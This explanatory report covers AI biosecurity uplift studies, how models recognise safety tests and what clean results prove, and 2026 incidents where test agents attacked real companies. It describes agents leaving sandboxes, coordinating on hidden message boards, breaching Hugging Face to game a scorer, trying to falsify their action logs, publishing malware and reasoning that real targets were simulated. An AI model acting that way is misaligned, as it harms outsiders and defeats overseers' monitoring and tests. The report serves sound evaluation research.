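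By 2025, developers were reporting larger effects. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that in Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on relevant tasks by a factor of 2.53. This was enough for the company to apply AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards. Zhang and colleagues describe the task as acquiring bioweapons. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. In groups that small, one unusually good participant can change the measured improvement considerably.

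A company may nonetheless be right to act on such weak evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Meeting that standard takes much less evidence than showing that the models do help. Transformer reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the real world.

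### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one longer task, with or without AI.

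Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The effect is still large, and the whole interval is well above 1, the value for no difference.

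On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so the result does not show that novices with AI match experts who also have it. On a molecular biology test, the experts outscored novices with AI, 32.5% to 25.3%.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every novice the key paper, so nobody had to search for it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If their explanation is right, part of AI's benefit elsewhere came from finding the right source.

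Models working alone often scored higher than novices using models. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices using AI. People who learn to use the models better could therefore gain more than these participants did.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of AI users gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards do little to reduce misuse. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because participants were answering test questions, not asking for help with an attack, and someone who does not mention a safeguard may never have triggered one.

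### Novices in a laboratory

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, is the largest of its kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day, five days a week. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

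The tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but participants produced only a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. They received goals without instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

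AI users succeeded at growing cells more often than the internet group (68.8% to 55.3%, a ratio of 1.25 with an interval of roughly 0.97 to 1.60), and did so about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7% to 62.5%. That comparison is less reliable because the people who dropped out of one group may differ from those who dropped out of the other.

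AI was much less useful for assembling DNA, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group, who never used it in the trial, became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

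Transformer summarised the trial as finding that language models "didn't significantly help". In statistics, this means that chance could easily have produced a result like this one if AI made no difference at all. It doesn't mean that the models didn't help much, as it would in ordinary English. This trial's result would also have been quite likely if AI made a substantial difference.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and because the trial had only nine successes, it could detect only a very large effect. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to reach the usual 5% threshold, so even 12, more than twice as many, would have counted as "no significant difference".

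A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, their trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect, so a null result would have been more likely than not. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance of detecting it would have been 73%.

The confidence interval is more informative than the verdict. It runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by more than two and a half, or anything in between. But the trial makes a fivefold or tenfold increase unlikely for novices with mid-2025 models, and some of the more alarming predictions would need an increase that big.

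Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

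They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who gets far in a task also counts towards its earlier steps. Still, the results together fit a modest benefit better than none.

The trial was easier than real misuse in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some tasks. The models also lacked the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) that released products may have. But the trial probably understated what a determined person could do in other ways, because participants couldn't study at home, the work ended after eight weeks, and 40% of the AI users never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues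 warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, and MIT Technology Review described AI-assisted bioweapons as one of the extinction scenarios that people in the industry feared. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) cited a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon".

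Business Insider collected replies from researchers who thought the most extreme scenarios were exaggerated. 凤凰网's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, includes the views of Anselm Levskaya, a Google engineer who has built DNA synthesisers and worked on engineering viruses. Levskaya said that a sequence on a computer is only the start, because somebody still has to build it in a laboratory, produce the virus and test whether it can replicate and spread. These properties depend on complex biology, Levskaya said, and nobody can simply design them at a computer. Eric Xing, president of an AI university in Abu Dhabi, said that people who equate a blueprint with a virus are either lying for attention or ignorant.

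A recent experiment supports the sceptics' description of the work involved. A team at Stanford used an AI model to design viruses that infect only bacteria. Futurism's *Going Viral* reports that 16 of the 302 designs worked when the researchers built them. About 95% failed, and it took trained people with a laboratory to find out which ones, although a team able to test that many designs needs only one that works. Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) reported that health security experts at Johns Hopkins praised the team's precautions but thought existing safeguards insufficient.

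Levskaya and Xing are right about the gap between having a design and making a virus, but how much AI helps people cross it is a separate question. The laboratory trial tested this, though its results are already old. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. When the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was releasing Opus 4.6, which it called its strongest biology model. No laboratory trial of comparable size seems to have tested later models.

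Newer models might not change the result, because they cannot supply the manual skill a novice lacks. But the models themselves caused some of the failures in 2025 by suggesting wrong DNA sequences. If a later model avoids that error, it could help considerably with the task on which AI was least useful.

Automation may also reduce the need for practical skill. Turner, a researcher at the University of Virginia, describes an announcement by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks that GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 biological experiments. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, takes the middle position that physical obstacles still matter but are weakening. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for building several layers of defence before anybody demonstrates an effective AI-enabled weapon. Defences take time to build, so this argument could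 hold even if the sceptics are right about current models.

Experts also disagree about whom to test. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled people than about novices, and thought a disgruntled virologist with AI was more likely to succeed than an untrained person. Exercises at Google and Anthropic, in which experts tried to get dangerous help from models, support this view. Transformer reports that the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, partly by agreeing with them too readily and leaving out detail. If so, a trial of novices could find a small average effect while leaving out the people who pose the greatest risk.

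A trial with trained biologists doing harmless tasks would test this directly. More of them would finish, so the researchers could also detect smaller effects. But attackers evidently lack more than skill, since the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year and biological attacks remain extremely rare.

There is little evidence from actual use. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid which country they were in while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. The cases show that people seek such help outside trials, but not that anybody made anything. Some users may also have hidden their location for reasons unrelated to their requests, such as living where Claude is unavailable.

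There have also been too few biological attacks to show whether attackers have mainly lacked knowledge, which AI could supply, or something else. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, compared with a huge number of cyberattacks.

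## Models that pass their safety tests: what a clean result says about use

When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it declined to publish full results from its blackmail test and two similar tests. In May 2026, it reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the evaluation. Anthropic's two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the second would trust the result more than Anthropic did when it released Haiku 4.5.

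Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes three tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame somebody for financial crimes. In all three, Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it might be in a test. Each test used many variations on one story, so Anthropic expected that the model had usually recognised the story even when it made no such remark. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency. It still reported that the model behaved almost perfectly, apart from a handful of edge cases that the model might have misunderstood.

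Kutasov and colleagues reported the perfect score and defined it as never engaging in blackmail. The bad edge cases may have come from the other two tests, in which case they don't contradict the score. The main text of the announcement doesn't repeat the warning that Haiku 4.5 had recognised the tests, though it acknowledges that Anthropic's auditing cannot yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action. Another weakness of the score is that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test.

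In its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic wrote that bad behaviour would have been a concern but that good behaviour gave no significant assurance. This is reasonable, because a model that blackmails somebody has a fault even if the test is obvious, while a model that behaves well may be doing so because it recognises the test. Anthropic still thought it very unlikely that Haiku 4.5 was hiding urgent problems, partly because the model's abilities were more limited. Most of the reassurance came from a similar model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose internal workings had been examined and which had behaved well in use.

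### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, is to read what the model writes. Anthropic had another model conduct and score 830 test conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, which showed clear signs of suspicion in 9% of them, over three times the rate for Claude Opus 4.1. In an earlier version of the audit, which did not filter out unrealistic scenarios, Haiku 4.5's rate was over seven times Opus 4.1's, so filtering helped but did not solve the problem. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than its predecessors.

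These counts are a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. They may also become less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. If a model voices suspicion less often, it could therefore be only because it is writing less.

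Researchers can also check a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test. *Claude Knows When You're Testing It*, a blog post by jeibros, describes how Anthropic did this with a tool that translates the activity into sentences. During the blackmail test, one translation read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude wrote nothing like that in its reply. The tool found such unspoken suspicion in fewer than 1% of real conversations and in 16% to 26% of safety tests. A language model produces the translations, so any one sentence may be wrong, but such errors are less likely to explain the difference between real conversations and tests.

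A third method is to show a model transcripts and ask which are tests, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.2. Models do this well. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites earlier work in which models did much better than chance even after researchers had removed explicit clues.

But a model that can tell tests from conversations when asked may still not notice that it is in a test. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. An employee who is told that some emails in a pile are fake may sort them almost perfectly, then click on a fake one on a busy morning because they didn't think to check. Similarly, a model in the middle of a job has to think to ask whether it is in a test. The test result becomes misleading only if the model also acts on the answer. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*,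 therefore treat models' propensity to distinguish tests from deployment separately from their ability to do so.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

This objection is somewhat weaker for recent models, because they do consider without prompting whether they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and discussed the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test.

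However, a model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and the 96% figure has no comparison with ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 also asked itself this question in 96% of its real tasks and could not tell the answer, asking would not help it behave better in tests than elsewhere. If it asked in only 1% of real tasks, the 96% figure would be much more worrying.

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, and Anthropic said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

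Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during its audits. In 43% of transcripts, a judge model concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave almost no estimate of the direction or size of these changes. The 43% would include any cases where the model became reckless because it thought nobody real could be hurt, as well as cases where it became more careful because it suspected a test, and only the added care would make the model look safer than it is.

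### What recognising a test does to behaviour

The most direct way to find out whether a clean score depends on the model recognizing the test is to change its awareness and keep everything else the same. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of tests during post-training, and how Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with tests. The model then failed the blackmail scenario about 7% of the time, as Lynch and colleagues reported, so its clean score depended partly on recognizing the test. Still, 7% is far below the rates of most models in the original study, so recognition probably doesn't account for the whole improvement.

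Adding a sentence to the prompt is a cruder version of the same experiment. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a test that tempts models to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When an opening line said that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

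Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's other trap-like environments, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. peralice calls the work very tentative, and a single ordinary task is weak evidence. Still, we would expect this result if the model had learned to avoid recognisable traps without becoming much more honest in general.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated produced no significant change, but telling it the correct purpose or a false one changed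 its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

This may help to reconcile the two results, since peralice's added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. An agent that thinks a test is about speed may ignore a warning that it would heed in real use, and one that knows the test is about honesty may behave better than usual. A model can also suspect a test and still behave plainly badly. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

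A model that deliberately hid harmful aims would be the hardest case. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* includes the argument that Sonnet 4.5 also behaved well in situations it could easily meet in use, where it had no way of recognising a test. The reply was that a model hiding harmful aims would behave well there too, because real uses vastly outnumber tests and it could wait for the rare occasions when it was very confident that nobody was testing it.

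Santos-Grueiro makes the same point formally: if anything in an interaction reveals whether it is a test, no finite amount of good behaviour can distinguish a safe model from one that complies only under observation. This limits what tests can prove, but it gives no reason to think that any particular model is scheming. Testers can also make the strategy harder by making tests more like real work, so that a scheming model can less often tell whether it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro also trained small open models not to use such clues, which reduced several planted faults but was not guaranteed to remove them.

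### No failures in a thousand trials

Even if a model never recognised a test, a clean result would leave room for a large number of failures. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% standard, is the one for which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

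After 1,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. To bring the bound down to one in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would pass tests of different sizes without a single failure:

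| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first two columns match the sizes of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and of the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed. Test sets of these sizes are good at catching common failures but nearly useless for catching rare ones.

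Kaur uses this to defend safety tests as well as to criticise them. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. A clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. Even a run with one failure would favour the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time would fail about five times on average. If the two possible rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, however, the same clean run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

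### Independent trials and matching conditions

Kaur sets three conditions for inferring from a test that a model is safe in use. The sample must be large enough, the test's inputs must represent those that occur in deployment, and the model's good behaviour must extend beyond the particular prompts in the test, so that a pass shows more than that the model has learned to pass. Real tests often meet none of these conditions fully.

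The effective sample is usually smaller than the number of prompts, because testers write many prompts by varying a few templates. A model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well, so each extra version adds little information. Statisticians approximate the effective sample size by dividing the number of prompts, $n$, by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts in each family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. With 1,000 prompts in families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the test is worth about 294 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%, or 100,000 failures in 10 million uses. Haiku 4.5's suite is a more extreme case because it has only three stories, and even thousands of runs would provide evidence only about those three.

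Testers can also count the wrong thing. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adjusting each in light of the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. Kaur notes that Anthropic once reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. That is a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published figures.

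The second condition fails if a model misbehaves mainly in situations that the test leaves out. The $3/n$ bound then applies only to the tested situations, and no number of clean trials puts an upper limit on the rate elsewhere. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference is partly intentional, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attacking anything. It is unknown whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, since no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

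On the third condition, Kaur points to published attacks that get harmful answers from models by putting a request in the past tense, translating it or encoding it. A model that refuses harmful requests only when they are worded in familiar ways can still get a perfect score if the test uses only those wordings.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Nobody can run three million careful trials of every dangerous behaviour, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each trial. Jones and colleagues do this by measuring how close the model came to failing.

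In an invented example, testers send a model 1,000 queries and get no dangerous answers. They also use the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word to calculate how likely a dangerous answer to each query was. The chance was one in a million for the tenth-riskiest query and one in 100,000 for the riskiest. The highest risk thus seems to grow tenfold whenever the number of queries does. If the trend holds, the riskiest of 100,000 queries would have a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer. Testers who only counted dangerous answers would have missed this trend.

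The real method fits the trend with the statistics of extremes, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Like flood forecasting, it works only if the largest events come from the same process as the smaller ones. If a model fails only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, near-misses on other prompts give no warning. And if the model recognises the queries as tests, the method will project only how it behaves in tests.

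Testers can also make each trial more informative. Kaur compares how often a procedure brings out harmful behaviour in dangerous models and in acceptable ones. If an expert's attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attack shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts with a one-in-1,000 failure rate would need about 4,400 clean trials to match that. But if the attack also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, even though it still succeeds against 90% of dangerous ones.

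To measure how often a safety test catches a fault, testers need a model with a known fault, and Kaur found that companies rarely report how often their tests catch one. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audit could catch models it had trained to sabotage the company overtly. This makes a clean audit stronger evidence against overt sabotage. A model trained to hide its sabotage would be a harder and more relevant test of the audit.

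### The evaluation gap and data from real use

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". The report also notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cited Claude Opus 4.6's strong awareness of being tested as one reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment. UK AISI saw no sign in Opus 4.7 of the sabotage it had found in another Claude model, but cautioned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

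One response is to build the test from real usage, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations. The prompts then match what people send and give the model few signs that it is being tested.

Replaying past conversations works best for detecting behaviour that is fairly common. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10 million, a developer would need to replay about 30 million independent conversations without a failure. The conversations also come from users of an older model. Users may give a more capable model different work or more access to their files and accounts, and attackers will certainly try new methods.

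Developers can fill some of these gaps by monitoring models in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use alongside conventional tests, simulated deployment and audits by adversarial testers. Monitoring covers real tasks and real exposure, but any harm it detects has already begun. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is also starting to track the difference between agents' behaviour in tests and in use. If a company knew how far, and in which direction, its past tests had been wrong, it could correct the next result.

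A clean result also applies only to the version that passed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version, shortly before release, but a model can do serious damage inside the company long before then. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it. Apollo wants outside testers to have the same access as employees so they can examine models while the company is still building and using them.

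## The cybersecurity tests of 2026 that reached real companies

Safety tests can harm people outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders' computer systems, or tried to, during tests of hacking ability. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data called the flag. The testers had switched off safeguards that normally block such work so that they could measure the most the models could do.

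### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents involved in the incident ran on a research model that the company had never meant to release. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that also took part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few employees used it. The test lacked the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviews of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

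Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and since May some agents in training had been using it to leave one another messages. In July, agents taking ExploitGym did the same and also reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the service.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers, took credentials for its internal services, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and stored files in someone's account at a firm OpenAI has not named. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

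Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led its security team to the agents. The team found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

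OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI's August technical report as an account of missed signals. An internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents had built a new message board by the next day.

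### What METR and Redwood Research found, and what they could check

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

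The agents were mostly trying to cheat on tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the specified way, though they did not intend this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the public paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn more about the scorer so they could get past this check. OpenAI's version did not include the check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

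Some agents refused to take part, and one called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical". However, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined in. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts show them trying this in small, obvious ways. In the cases METR examined, the agents wrote that they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer and did not mention deceiving people.

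The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had unusually good access, but within limits that OpenAI set. OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it.

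Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had lied. The number of messages is better established than the agents' motives, because the evidence about motives depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol selected and summarised the agents' reasoning.

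### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs in all. Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests. In its prompts, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

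The models therefore did not have to break out of anything, but Good Morning America reported that Anthropic's models "had escaped" and attributed the claim to the company.

Anthropic announced a fourth incident on 9 September. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case as serious.

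| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and took user data | In the most aggressive run, it deleted a user's account and later lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
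| Internal research model | Lost contact with its practice target, searched the internet and broke into another company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its practice target, then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's information | It used up its allowance of text |

The Opus 4.6 case is the most favourable to the model. When the model found that it could no longer complete the task, it used a command for giving up, but the command did nothing because the testers had set it up wrongly. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

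### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's main reasons were that it had given the models false information, that the models had repeatedly described the systems they met as simulated in their written reasoning, and that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

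By 31 August, Anthropic was describing both an operational failure and two alignment problems in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the September report, it named these problems biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (persisting with a task even when this could do harm). Anthropic still considered the open connection the immediate cause, but acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

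The Mythos 5 transcript changed the company's mind the most. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the software, the model assumed they were part of the exercise.

Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run individually to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, during the period when it was investigating whether its surroundings were real, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

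This comparison is weaker than it looks because the copies saw each piece without the rest of the transcript, whereas the original model had read in its instructions that it had no internet access. Even an unbiased reader would interpret ambiguous evidence differently after being told that. The gap shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, but the testers' false statement may explain part of the gap.

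The change in Mythos 5's answers during the run is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the software, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers. By about its 250th action, it said so in only around 15%, although it had since seen more evidence that the internet was real. If the model had merely been misinformed, that evidence should have made it more likely to say that its actions might affect real systems.

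The model admitted possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when the researchers told it that the answer was a private note its operators would not see. When it admitted possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found weak signs that it was less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed, but the company considers those results inconclusive on their own.

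### What happened when researchers changed the evidence

Anthropic's most informative experiments used resampling, in which researchers take a transcript up to a chosen point, change one detail, and have the model continue from there many times. If the model behaves differently, the changed detail is probably the cause.

Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with added technical details suggesting that the systems were real. When the model was about to commit to publishing the software, these details raised the share of reruns in which it noted that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without them. In reruns from an earlier point, the details also made little difference to how often it kept acting outside its sandbox.

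When one line stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original plan, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Merely noticing that it might be dealing with outsiders did not make it stop. This contrast supports the charge of recklessness better than any interpretation of its beliefs does.

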